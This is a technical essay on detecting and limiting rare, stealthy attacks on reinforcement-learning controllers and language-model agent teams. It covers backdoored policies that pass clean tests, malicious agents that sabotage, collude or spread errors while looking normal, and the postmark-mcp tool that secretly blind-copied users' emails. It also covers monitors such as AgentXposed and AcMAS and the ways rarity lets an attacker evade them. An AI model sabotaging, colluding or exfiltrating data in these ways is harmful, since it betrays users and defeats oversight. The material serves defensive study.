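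The tests used two artificial road networks, with 16 and 55 road segments, and a 76-segment model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The alternative detector learned the normal pattern of travel times and flagged unlikely ones. The equilibrium detector did better than the best alternative by 4%, 34% and 14% respectively. Against the strongest attacker found, it appears to have limited the deviation from normal travel time to 35%, 24% and 38%, although the results section has "by" these amounts and the conclusion has "to 34%". An attacker that adapts can therefore still cause long delays.

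The procedure provably reaches an equilibrium only if each new attacker and detector is the best possible. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones, so an attacker that training missed could do more damage. Eghtesad and colleagues also treat the game as equivalent to one in which each side's gain is the other's loss, because they take the false-alarm penalty to depend only on the detector. But whether an alarm is false also depends on whether the attacker is attacking. This matters most when attacks are rare, because nearly all alarms are then false.

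### Teams facing an adversary of unknown aim

All these games assume that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) point out that a compromised agent may have another aim or may just be faulty, and that the best response to the worst attacker can work poorly against a different one. Their method, BATPAL, trains a team to estimate how harmful a compromised member is and adjust to it.

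It starts by training a team in the ordinary way and uses that team to measure the severity of an attack:

severity = (normal return − return under attack) / (normal return − lowest return the attacker could cause)

Severity runs from 0 to 1, and Kazari and Dán divide it into four equal bands. For each band, they train an adversary to harm the new team as much as it can while keeping its severity, measured against the original team, within the band. The new team trains against these adversaries at the same time. A recurrent network uses each agent's own observations to estimate which teammate is compromised, if any, and which band its severity falls in. The agent's policy takes this estimate as an input.

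Suppose a team normally earns 100 and the worst attack reduces this to 20. A policy designed for the worst of all attacks may earn up to 80 less than the best response to a milder attack. A policy designed for the mildest of the four bands earns at most 20 less than the best response to any attack in that band. The proof assumes that the agents see the full state and that the policy is designed for the right band, so the bound doesn't directly cover a team that has to estimate the band while acting.

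The experiments used food collection on a grid, a three-agent task called Spread, and StarCraft II battles. The table compares BATPAL with ordinary training and three earlier robust methods. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score against an adversary that none of the methods had trained against and that put extra weight on behaving normally. Scores run from 0 to 1, and for StarCraft they are the share of battles won.

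| | Ordinary training | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food collection | 0.97 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.24 | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.24 |
| Spread | 0.99 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.05 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 0.96 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.74 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | 1.00 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.83 |

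BATPAL was best or close to best in all four tasks. It did less well in the smaller StarCraft battle against its own training adversary from the mildest band, winning 66% of the time, while Gen-Maxmin won 84% and RAP won 79%.

The agents' estimates were essential. In the same battle, against an unseen adversary that simply minimised the team's reward, BATPAL won 72% of the time with the estimates and 33% without them. When the policy was given the true identity and band during training instead of an estimate, it won 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that a band describes how harmful an attack is but not how the attacker behaves, so a policy that relies fully on this label performs badly against new behaviour. A policy trained against four fixed adversaries, each with a different balance between harm and stealth, won 42%.

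### What worst-case training costs when nobody attacks

Robust training can lower performance when there is no attack, as the food-collection row of the table shows. With no attack, Gen-Maxmin scored 0.18 less than ordinary training, and under attack it scored 0.15 more, so it raises the average score only if more than about 55% of episodes are attacked. EIR-MAPPO was worse than ordinary training in both conditions. In the larger StarCraft battle, Gen-Maxmin did no worse than ordinary training when there was no attack, and it more than doubled the share of battles won under attack. The loss in performance therefore depends heavily on the task, and an engineer has to measure it for each system.

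BATPAL avoided this loss of performance in all four tasks, probably because its agents can respond differently when none of them seems to be compromised. This result is encouraging, especially since training treated every type of adversary as equally likely, which made attacks far more common than they would be in use.

Other researchers let the engineer set the balance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weighs ordinary against worst-case performance with a number α between 0 and 1. The controller changes to a safer action when

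gain in the worst case > α / (1 − α) × loss in ordinary performance

In the two-route example, moving from A to B improves the worst case by 995 and worsens ordinary performance by 3, so the sender moves unless α is above about 0.997. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier one of κ = 0.003, and the engineer still has to choose the value of α.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) replaces the choice of a weight on robustness with a requirement on worst-case performance, which the engineer sets. Its methods are for attackers that can slightly falsify every observation. Training raises the weight while the policy violates the requirement and lowers it once the policy meets it. The requirement may be easier to choose than a weight, because it describes how much loss the operator can absorb.

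*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) prepares several policies in advance, each better than the others against some attack, and then adapts the choice among them during use. This suits an attacker whose actions show up in the controller's results. The relay on route A would give the controller very little to adapt to, since hundreds of deliveries often pass without an attack.

### Attack rates in the experiments

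None of these experiments tests an attacker that acts as rarely as the relay. Bozkurt and colleagues' attacker can act at every step and holds back for only a few moves at a time. In the traffic game, the attacker adds false delays at every step until the detector stops it. Kazari and Dán's adversary controls its agent for the whole episode. In the smaller StarCraft battle, the version that tries to look normal still cut the win rate of ordinarily trained agents from 96% to 38%. Tests elsewhere use similarly high rates, including an experiment in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) in which the attacker alters the rewards on 40% of steps.

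BATPAL's bands show why results at high rates may not hold at low rates. An attacker that does 0.1% of the greatest possible harm falls in the mildest band, which extends up to 25%. The training adversary for that band does as much harm as the band allows, so the team learns to recognise an attacker that may be hundreds of times as harmful as the rare one and much easier to notice. Adding narrower bands near zero would give the team closer examples, but its estimates would then need as many observations as any other monitor's, far more than an episode of 150 steps provides.

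## Testing a policy against rare attacks

An engineer who expects an attacker to strike as rarely as the relay on route A has to test the policy against such attacks directly. The simplest test is to run the policy many times and count the failures. But when attacks are rare, a test of ordinary length will often find no failures even if the policy is unsafe.

### What clean runs prove

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction f of runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, so a long clean test would be very unlikely if f were high. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs:

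f = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the chance of error the engineer accepts. At 5% (95% confidence), f is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, gives this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. To claim that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the engineer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 46,000 at 99% confidence. If one run fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 47,000 runs.

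These figures assume a simulator in which the engineer knows whether an attack caused each failure. If ordinary failures can hide the attacks, the test needs the far larger samples given by the sample-size formula.

Carter and Woolson warn against calling a drug treatment harmless because a small trial found no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that the thoroughness of a study's search for harm also matters. A test that records only whether a delivery arrived will count a run with a damaging delay as harmless. Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If 30,000 runs use only 100 different starting conditions, and those conditions mostly determine the outcome, the runs provide evidence closer to that of 100 independent runs.

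Retraining until a policy passes weakens the result too. A policy that fails at a rate of one in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-run test. If the engineer tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A policy that passes after retraining therefore needs a fresh test.

A bigger problem is that the clean runs may contain very few attacks. If one delivery in 1,000 is attacked, 30,000 deliveries contain about 30 attacks. If no delivery fails, the overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but the policy could still fail in almost 10% of attacks. An attacker that later acts ten times as often could then cause almost ten times as many failures as the limit allows. If the attacker recognises the test and behaves normally throughout, the clean runs provide no evidence about how the policy handles attacks.

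### Simulating attacks more often than they happen

Importance sampling, introduced earlier for training, also works for testing. Each run's weight is its natural probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose the engineer simulates 10,000 deliveries and attacks 10% of them instead of 0.1%. Of the 1,000 attacked deliveries, 200 fail, and all the others succeed. As in the training example, each failure has a weight of 0.01, so the estimated failure rate is

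200 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. This estimate is typically off by about 7%. At the natural rate, 10,000 deliveries would contain about ten attacks and two failures, and the estimate would typically be off by about 70%. Reducing that error to 7% would take about a million deliveries.

The answer still depends on the assumed attack rate of 0.1%. It is safer to report the failure rate per attack, 20% in this case, because the engineer can multiply that by any attack rate. (This breaks down if the attacker picks its moments differently when it attacks less often.)

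The estimate becomes unreliable when the simulation includes too few failures of a particular kind. Suppose the attacker also forges a message in one delivery in 10,000, which always causes a failure, but the simulation includes a forgery only once in 100,000 deliveries, so each of these failures has a weight of 10. About 90% of 10,000-delivery tests will contain no forgery and estimate the failure rate at about 2 in 10,000. Most of the others will contain one and estimate it at about 12 in 10,000. The average over many tests is correct, at 3 in 10,000, but a single test will probably give a figure that is too low.

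Weights also become extreme in long tasks. At the natural rate of 0.1% per step, about 86% of 150-step episodes contain no attack. A simulator with attacks on 10% of steps almost never produces an attack-free episode, and any it does produce gets a weight of about six million. A typical simulated episode has 15 attacks and a weight close to zero. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the number of attacks in each episode. At the natural rate, about 13% of episodes contain one attack and 1% contain two, so separate tests with zero, one and two attacks, weighted at 86%, 13% and 1%, cover almost all episodes.

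### Searching for the worst case

An engineer who wants to find and fix failures can search for the situations in which a trained policy is most likely to fail, rather than sample situations at their natural frequency. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a driving simulator, where a failure was a collision with a wall, and a simulated humanoid robot, where it was a fall. The typical humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random episodes, more than the robot was trained on, would have a 6.5% chance of containing no fall.

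Their search works as follows:

1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed and whether the policy failed.
2. Train a neural network on this record to predict the chance of failure from given starting conditions.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random and run the finished policy from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat the third step until the policy fails.

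The training record is useful because a policy fails much more often early in training. The predicted probabilities can be far too high without harming the search, as long as the riskiest situations rank highest. But the method assumes that the finished policy fails in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions.

The table compares this guided search with random testing. The first two rows give the median over five policies.

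| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

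The last two rows are for estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Guided testing saves less here than in a search for a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues sample each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted failure probability, then apply importance weights. A situation with a 1% predicted chance of failure is therefore sampled a tenth as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one with a predicted chance of 100%.

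They acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure in some situations. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random results if they include at least several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone.

They also used both methods to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen with guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

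This search varies only the starting conditions, within their normal range, so it would not find a stealth attack unless the engineer added attacks to it. For a compromised node, the engineer would also have to let the search vary the attack's timing and target. A policy's early versions might not be vulnerable to the same attacks as the finished one.

Falsification, a related field, is the search for a complete sequence of events in which a control system breaks a stated requirement. Engineers can study such a counterexample to learn why the system failed. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) describe falsification methods that use random search, graph search and, more recently, reinforcement learning. However, they point out that one of the learning-based methods ignores the system's own policy, so an attacker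 could not directly use the failure it finds.

Another approach is to freeze the policy and train an attacker against it, as in the MIR3 tests described earlier. This can find attacks that depend on timing, but training may miss a more damaging attacker, as with the traffic detector.

### Occasional interference with safety-trained policies

Some policies learn under explicit safety constraints. Training scores each violation separately from the reward and seeks the highest reward that keeps the average violation score below a limit.

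Jiang and colleagues argue that attacks on the reward and attacks on safety need separate study. An attack that lowers a self-driving car's reward may only make it arrive late, while an attack on its safety constraint may make it crash. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add that an attack can cause safety violations while increasing the reward. For example, a robot that breaks its speed limit may cover more ground. If a test measures only reward, such an attack could look like an improvement.

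According to Fan and colleagues, earlier attacks on safety-trained policies interfered at every step. They found that falsifying the policy's sensor readings only at selected moments can be enough to cause violations. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and the average cost per episode for their most effective attacker.

| Simulated task | Safe episodes, no attack | Safe episodes, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked |
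|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two walls | 96% | under 10% | 1.3 | over 400 |
| Reaching a goal among eight obstacles | 41% | 10% | 9.2 | over 60 |
| Swimming within a speed limit and a lane | 72% | under 10% | 3.7 | over 100 |

Two of these policies were not very safe to begin with. The policy for the obstacle task broke its constraint in most episodes with no attack, although it was trained with a cost limit of zero.

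The attacker in the table also had major advantages, because it knew the policy and how the system responds, and it used the largest falsifications tested. In the circling task, halving the size of the falsifications reduced the paper's measure of damage per unit of interference from 0.57 to 0.05. An attacker that knew neither the policy nor the system scored 0.01 even with full-size falsifications, the same as random noise. The paper's text nevertheless describes this attacker as significantly better than the simpler attacks.

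The "occasional" attacks were also too frequent to count as rare in the sense of the two-route example. Judging by the rule for choosing when to attack, the attacker interfered on roughly a tenth of the steps, 100 times the relay's attack rate.

Random noise had almost no effect on any of the three policies, so testing with noise alone would have made them look robust. An engineer testing an in-house policy should give the simulated attacker full knowledge of it, which is easy to do. Fan and colleagues suggest training policies on adversarial interference or designing constraints that are harder for an attacker to infer, but they test neither defence.

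### Several compromised agents

In *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two to four members of a StarCraft II team are compromised and work together. In the simplest version, they share what they see and attack all the time. In another, they attack together, but only at promising moments. In the last, each compromised agent decides separately whether to attack or to behave normally and pass on what it sees. The honest agents' policies stay fixed throughout.

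Sharing observations raised the attackers' reward by 0.07% to about 6.5% compared with the best of five methods in which compromised agents acted independently. Doubling the colluding agents from two to four raised it by 11% to 25%, depending on the map. The number of compromised agents therefore seems to matter more than whether they collude, though the attackers' reward is only a rough guide to how many battles the team loses.

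On one map, a fourth independent attacker reduced the total reward for one method. Niu and colleagues suggest that uncoordinated attackers may interfere with each other. A test with several independent attackers could therefore underestimate the damage a coordinated group would do.

Agents that chose when to attack did more harm than agents that attacked about equally often at random times, and the detector flagged both groups at a similar rate. Randomly timed attacks are therefore a poor substitute for a real attacker's, even when the attack rate is right.

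The experiment used the detector by Kazari and colleagues described earlier, which compares each agent's actions with predictions. With three compromised agents on one map, it raised a total of 1.28 flags per step when they attacked constantly and 0.96 when each chose when to attack. The lower figure is still about one flag per agent every three steps, so these agents were stealthy only compared with those that attacked constantly. How suspicious they would look in practice depends on how often the detector flags honest agents at the same setting.

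Niu and colleagues also found that averaging over a longer window slowed detection, whereas Kazari and colleagues found that short windows slowed it. The results may differ because Niu and colleagues used the same alarm threshold for every window, but a shorter window normally needs a lower threshold to avoid false alarms. Engineers should therefore compare monitor settings at the same false-alarm rate.

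### Backdoors in the policy itself

The tests so far assume that the policy is sound and the attack comes from elsewhere. But the policy itself can be compromised by a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger like those described in the first section.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in policies for two simulated walking robots by corrupting the rewards during training. The policies performed 2.18% and 4.59% worse than normal without the trigger, but their performance fell by up to 82.31% and 71.27% when it was present. An engineer could easily mistake the small drops for ordinary variation between training runs.

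*SleeperNets* shows why a backdoor need not reduce normal performance. It proves that an adversary can alter the training problem so that every policy keeps its original value in normal situations. The best policy for the altered problem then performs as well as one without a backdoor until the trigger appears. In the theory, triggers lie outside the situations that normally occur, so a performance test drawn from normal situations never includes one, and even a million clean runs could not rule out any behaviour when the policy is triggered. In the paper's experiments, corrupting less than 0.05% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor.

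The guided search by Uesato and colleagues would not help much either. It searches only normal starting conditions, and its predictor learns from failures during training. If the policy carries out the attacker's chosen action in training, that may not be counted as a failure.

Measurements of these attacks are much easier to find than those of defences. Zhang and colleagues call for urgent work on defences, and *SleeperNets* leaves the detection of backdoors in use to future research. An engineer has no detection rate to rely on until someone has measured a defence on a similar policy.

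The attacker in *SleeperNets* needs control over part of the training process, for example through a compromised server, so it helps to secure that process and keep a separate record of the rewards. An operator can also run a second policy, trained independently, and investigate when the two disagree sharply. This could reveal a trigger in use, unless the adversary corrupted both policies. A fixed limit on the policy's actions, enforced by separate software, would reduce the damage even if nobody noticed the trigger.

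### A test list

The engineer should set the acceptable failure rate for each condition below before testing. If five limits each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%. Using 99% confidence for each keeps that chance to at most 5%. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 46,000 runs per condition without a failure.

- Attack rates above and below the assumed one: Test from a hundredth of the assumed rate to a hundred times it, a much wider range than in the test with κ fixed. In the two-route example, a sender trained with κ = 0.001 stays on route A, where its average cost is 5.01 per delivery at the bottom of that range and 105 at the top.
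- Targeted timing: Run the same number of attacks at random moments and then at the most harmful moments that a search can find. If the second test does much more damage, an average attack rate is a poor guide to the risk.
- More than one bad node: Increase the number of compromised nodes one at a time, and let them share information. Include combinations that remove the safe alternative, such as compromised relays on both routes.
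- Loss of the monitor: Test the policy with the monitor stuck in each of its modes. The sender in the previous section uses route A for valuable deliveries only during inspections, at an average cost of about 5.015. If the monitor wrongly reports a permanent inspection and the relay keeps attacking 20% of valuable deliveries, the cost rises to 7. A sender that always uses route B for valuable deliveries doesn't depend on the monitor and still pays about 5.03.
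- No attack: Compare the policy with an ordinarily trained one, and record constraint violations as well as reward.

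## Compromised agents and tools in language-model systems

A node in a language-model system can be an agent (a language model with an assigned role and a set of tools) or anything the agent relies on, such as a tool, a memory store or an outside service. Several agents often share a task, with one planning it, others doing the parts and another checking the result. An adversary can compromise an agent by changing its instructions, planting false entries in its memory or altering what its tools return. Because agents communicate in plain language, a compromised agent can also persuade an honest one to make a mistake, which a compromised router can't do.

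### Ordinary errors and how to score results

Honest agents fail much more often than honest routers. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how often teams of agents fail with and without a malicious member. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each team attempted 100 questions from each test set. The table covers teams whose members discuss a question as equals and then vote. The last column applies the sample-size formula to an attacker that causes one extra failure in every 1,000 tasks, with false-alarm and miss rates of 5%.

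| Test set | Failures, no attack | Failures, most damaging attack | Tasks needed to detect the rare attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4% | 33% | 420,000 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 15% | 27% | 1.4 million |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 16% | 49% | 1.5 million |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42% | 54% | 2.6 million |

In the two-route example, where 2% of deliveries failed for ordinary reasons, it took 212,000 deliveries to detect the relay. The attacker in the third column acts in every task, so about 20 scored programming tasks would be enough to detect it.

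Newer models probably fail less often on these questions, but people also give them harder work. The failure rate depends on how the agents are organised, too. In *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on teams of agents, GPT-4o teams failed 21% of harmless tasks with a central coordinator and 56% when agents handed the work to each other. An operator who reorganises the agents therefore has to estimate the ordinary failure rate again.

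Results are also harder to score than packet deliveries. A packet either arrives or doesn't, but a report can be subtly wrong, or correct but much worse than it should be. One of the attackers in *Who's the Mole?* only wastes time by raising needless concerns. On the general-knowledge questions, it cut accuracy from 85% to 83% but raised the team's use of tokens (the pieces of text that customers pay for) by 68%. A monitor that records only right and wrong answers would barely detect this attacker.

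When there is no answer key, researchers often ask another language model to judge the results. Kavathekar and colleagues do this, and also check which tools the agents used. The judge's mistakes add noise. If a judge scored the deliveries in the two-route example and misjudged 5% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, detecting the relay would take about 850,000 deliveries instead of 212,000. If the judge consistently accepts the attacker's bad results as good, its scores won't reveal the attack, however many deliveries it scores.

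### Agents that hide malicious intent

Xie and colleagues designed four attacks that look like normal teamwork. The malicious agent argues for a defensible but inferior answer, steers the team towards a slightly different problem, presents an invention as established fact, or delays the work. Their detection method, AgentXposed, looks for changes in an agent's apparent personality:

1. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty, using its role and early messages.
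2. It updates the scores as the conversation continues. An average change of more than one point triggers questioning.
3. It asks follow-up questions based on a police interrogation method and scores the replies.
4. It identifies suspects by how far their scores have moved.

The method did best against agents that argued for inferior answers, in teams with a fixed hierarchy. It caught 77.5% of them, and 83.8% of its flags were correct. These percentages match 62 of 80 agents caught, with 12 false flags. It caught only 56% of the delaying agents in teams of equals. Agents that stated false facts without disguise, or that had openly hostile personalities, were easier to detect, and the method caught up to 95% of them.

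The malicious agents misbehaved throughout. In the inferior-answer attack, for example, the agent was prompted to avoid the best solution "consistently". If an agent did this in only one conversation in 1,000, and AgentXposed still raised 12 false flags per 80 conversations, it would raise about 150 false flags in 1,000 conversations and, on average, less than one correct flag.

The original rates may also not carry over to other attacks. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, ran AgentXposed against attackers that spread wrong answers, and removing the agents it flagged often helped little. On school mathematics, removing them raised the share of agents with bad answers from 18% to 36%. These attacks differ from the ones AgentXposed was designed for, and the comparison comes from researchers with a competing method, so it is not a direct replication.

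### Compromised agents in the TAMAS benchmark

TAMAS has 50 tests for each of six attacks, spread over five fields such as finance and healthcare. Each team has four agents. In three of the attacks, the testers give one or more agents malicious instructions that last for the whole task. The table gives the range of success rates across ten models and three ways of organising the team in AutoGen, a framework for building such teams.

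| Attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| One agent sabotages the work | 20% to 70% |
| Agents with similar roles contradict each other | 4% to 32% |
| Agents collude on a harmful task | 0% to 34% |

The low rates for collusion may understate the risk, because the score dropped in several tests where one colluding agent completed its part and the other failed. Agents rarely refused in any of the three attacks. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the agents couldn't finish the harmful task, so more capable agents might succeed more often.

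TAMAS measures the harm done by compromised agents, not whether they are detected, and it never gives those agents honest instructions. Its figures are still useful for estimating the harm per attempt in a stealth attack. With GPT-4o and a central coordinator, the saboteur succeeded 38% of the time. If it tried on one task in 1,000 and each success caused one more task to fail, it would add 0.38 failures per 1,000 tasks to the 210 that ordinarily occur. Detecting that increase from the failure count would take about 12 million tasks. This assumes that an occasional saboteur succeeds as often per attempt as a constant one, but it might succeed more often by choosing when to act.

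### Honest agents misled by others

An agent that gives a bad answer may only be repeating what a compromised agent told it. Zhou and colleagues call an honest agent "infected" if it starts with a right answer and later gives a wrong one. In their tests on common-sense questions with no defence, 36% of agents gave bad answers after one round of discussion and 59% after three. A monitor that counts each agent's errors would therefore flag many honest agents.

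INFA-Guard uses a neural network that takes account of which agents send messages to which. For each agent, the inputs are its latest message, how that message differs from the one before, and the average of all its messages so far. The network then estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. An infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour, so if an agent is labelled infected but has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard either drops the label or searches nearby for an attacker it has missed.

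INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates most trustworthy, and uses a language model to rewrite the replies of infected agents. When Zhou and colleagues treated only the attackers, the rate of bad responses after three rounds was 11% higher under a memory attack and 30% higher under a tool attack than when they treated both groups.

The full INFA-Guard system cut bad responses from 67.5% to 2.1% in tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini teams. Here too, the attackers tried to mislead the team in every test, and the network learned from labelled examples of such attacks. The reported results also don't include how often INFA-Guard replaces an honest agent, which an operator would need to know if attacks were rare.

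A rare attack could be easier to notice in this setting than on a network route, because infected agents repeat the error and leave more messages to examine. But honest agents also talk each other out of correct answers without an attacker, and the definition of infection doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Detection from internal activations

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look inside the model instead of at its messages. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it produces a response. Their system, AcMAS, takes the list of activations h from the model's last layer at the end of each response. It compares h with μ, an average taken over honest responses, each scaled to length 1 first:

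δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

The score δ is small when h points in nearly the same direction as the honest average μ. AcMAS flags a response when δ is above 0.12. About 50 honest runs are enough to estimate μ, and the check takes a few milliseconds.

Across five kinds of test, AcMAS caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest ones. The paper reports good results over a range of "attack intensities", meaning the share of agents that are compromised, not how often each one attacks. The tests do not include an agent that is honest in most tasks.

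Even so, AcMAS suits rare attacks better than most methods do, because it scores each response separately and earlier good behaviour can't dilute the evidence. Suppose it catches 95% of malicious responses as they happen and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If an agent attacks in one response in 1,000, AcMAS would produce about 50 false flags for each correct one, and telling this agent from an honest one by counting flags would take about 630,000 responses.

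Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the remaining attacks. If AcMAS caught every malicious response, the count would still require about 570,000 responses. If AcMAS still caught 95% of them but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the count would require only about 17,000 responses.

AcMAS can partly avoid this problem because it doesn't have to decide whether the agent is compromised. It moves a flagged response's activations towards the honest average and has the model write the response again. This adds only about 12% to the computing time for that response, so a false flag causes little disruption. In the tests, this method cut the success rate of attacks from between 85% and 91% to between 2% and 5%. An earlier method that removes flagged agents was more disruptive. On a task with five specialised roles, it reduced the share of runs that produced a final answer from 96%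 to 68%.

The operator needs access to the model's activations, which usually means running an open model. Xu and colleagues also leave open how well AcMAS would resist an attacker that shifts its activations gradually.

An agent instructed to attack one task in 1,000 has those instructions during every task. Its activations might therefore reveal that it is compromised even while it behaves well, which would make rarity much less useful to the attacker. None of these four studies tests this. Checking activations for such instructions also wouldn't work for a backdoor trained into the model, which needs no written instructions, or for an ordinary software tool, which has no activations.

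### The postmark-mcp email tool

In September 2025, an email tool called postmark-mcp turned malicious. It let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect assistants to tools. Users installed it from npm, a public registry of software packages. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

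The Postmark-MCP package had sixteen clean versions, but the reported dates suggest they spanned only about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. The case shows that a working component can turn malicious in an update, but not that this attacker spent a long time building trust.

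After the update, the tool copied every email, so its attack rate was 1. The attack was still hard to notice because the emails reached the right people, who can't see blind copies. A monitor that counted failed deliveries would have detected nothing wrong, but one that recorded every recipient address could have exposed the tool from a single email.

The Hacker News reported that the package had 1,643 downloads in total, but that figure doesn't show how many people used it or how many emails the developer received. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that doesn't remove copies already installed. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advises anyone who has used the package since mid-September to uninstall it, replace any passwords or keys sent through it, and search their email logs for the developer's address.

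### Defences that don't depend on catching the node

Some defences limit the damage whether or not anyone identifies the compromised node. They are particularly useful against stealth attacks because they don't need a long record of the node's behaviour.

Narrow permissions restrict what a node can do, for example by letting an email tool write only to addresses the user has approved. The restriction has to sit outside the tool, since a malicious tool can ignore its own rules, and it has to cover the right action. Blocking postmark-mcp from contacting unknown servers might not have stopped the blind copies, because they could travel through the same email service as the legitimate messages. A check on the recipients would have stopped them. In the two-route example, a limit that cut the loss per attack from 1,000 to 10 would reduce the relay's average damage from 1 to 0.01 per delivery, even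 if nobody detected the compromise.

The closest measurements come from Zhou and colleagues, who compared several defences against the same attacks. AgentSafe uses prompts to control which agents can see which information, a weaker method than enforcing limits in software. Inspector is an independent reviewer that corrects agents' messages. The table gives the percentage of agents with wrong or malicious responses after three rounds, first for teams using GPT-4o-mini and then for teams using Qwen3-235B, a larger open model.

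| Defence | False arguments | Tool attack | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 79 | 68 / 14 | 38 / 44 |
| AgentSafe | 56 / 76 | 12 / 0.3 | 24 / 48 |
| Inspector | 27 / 76 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 34 |
| INFA-Guard | 23 / 13 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 9 |

AgentSafe worked well against tool attacks but hardly at all against false arguments. This is to be expected, because its permissions can block actions but can't ensure that permitted statements are true.

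Independent checks of results can also catch false statements. A check that stops 90% of the relay's attacks would cut the average damage from 1 to 0.1 per delivery, however rare the attacks are. Judged by average damage alone, such a check is worth up to 0.9 per delivery.

The Inspector results show that this defence depends heavily on the reviewer. It more than halved the effect of false arguments on the GPT-4o-mini teams but barely changed it on the Qwen3 teams. GPT-4o was the reviewer in both cases, and it may have had a clear advantage only over GPT-4o-mini. The defence also needed a lot of computation, since the reviewer read about 2.3 times as much text as the agents did.

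Some checks take much less work, such as running a program's tests, recomputing a sum or comparing an email's recipients with a list. Open-ended advice has no such test, so the operator depends on another model or a person to check it.

Pinning means installing one exact version of a tool and refusing automatic updates. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16. A user who had pinned an earlier version would therefore have avoided the attack. The entry appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, so waiting two weeks before accepting any update would also have worked, provided somebody else found the problem in the meantime.

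Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious, and it delays security fixes as well as attacks. Users also can't pin many outside services, whose owners can change them without asking. None of the studies above measures how many attacks pinning prevents.

Redundancy means giving the same task to several nodes and comparing the results. Suppose three agents answer independently, each is wrong 15% of the time, and all wrong answers agree. The majority is then wrong about 6% of the time, or 28% if one of the three is sabotaging the task. A saboteur that acts in one task in 1,000 therefore adds about 0.2 failures per 1,000 tasks, compared with 0.85 if it worked alone. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

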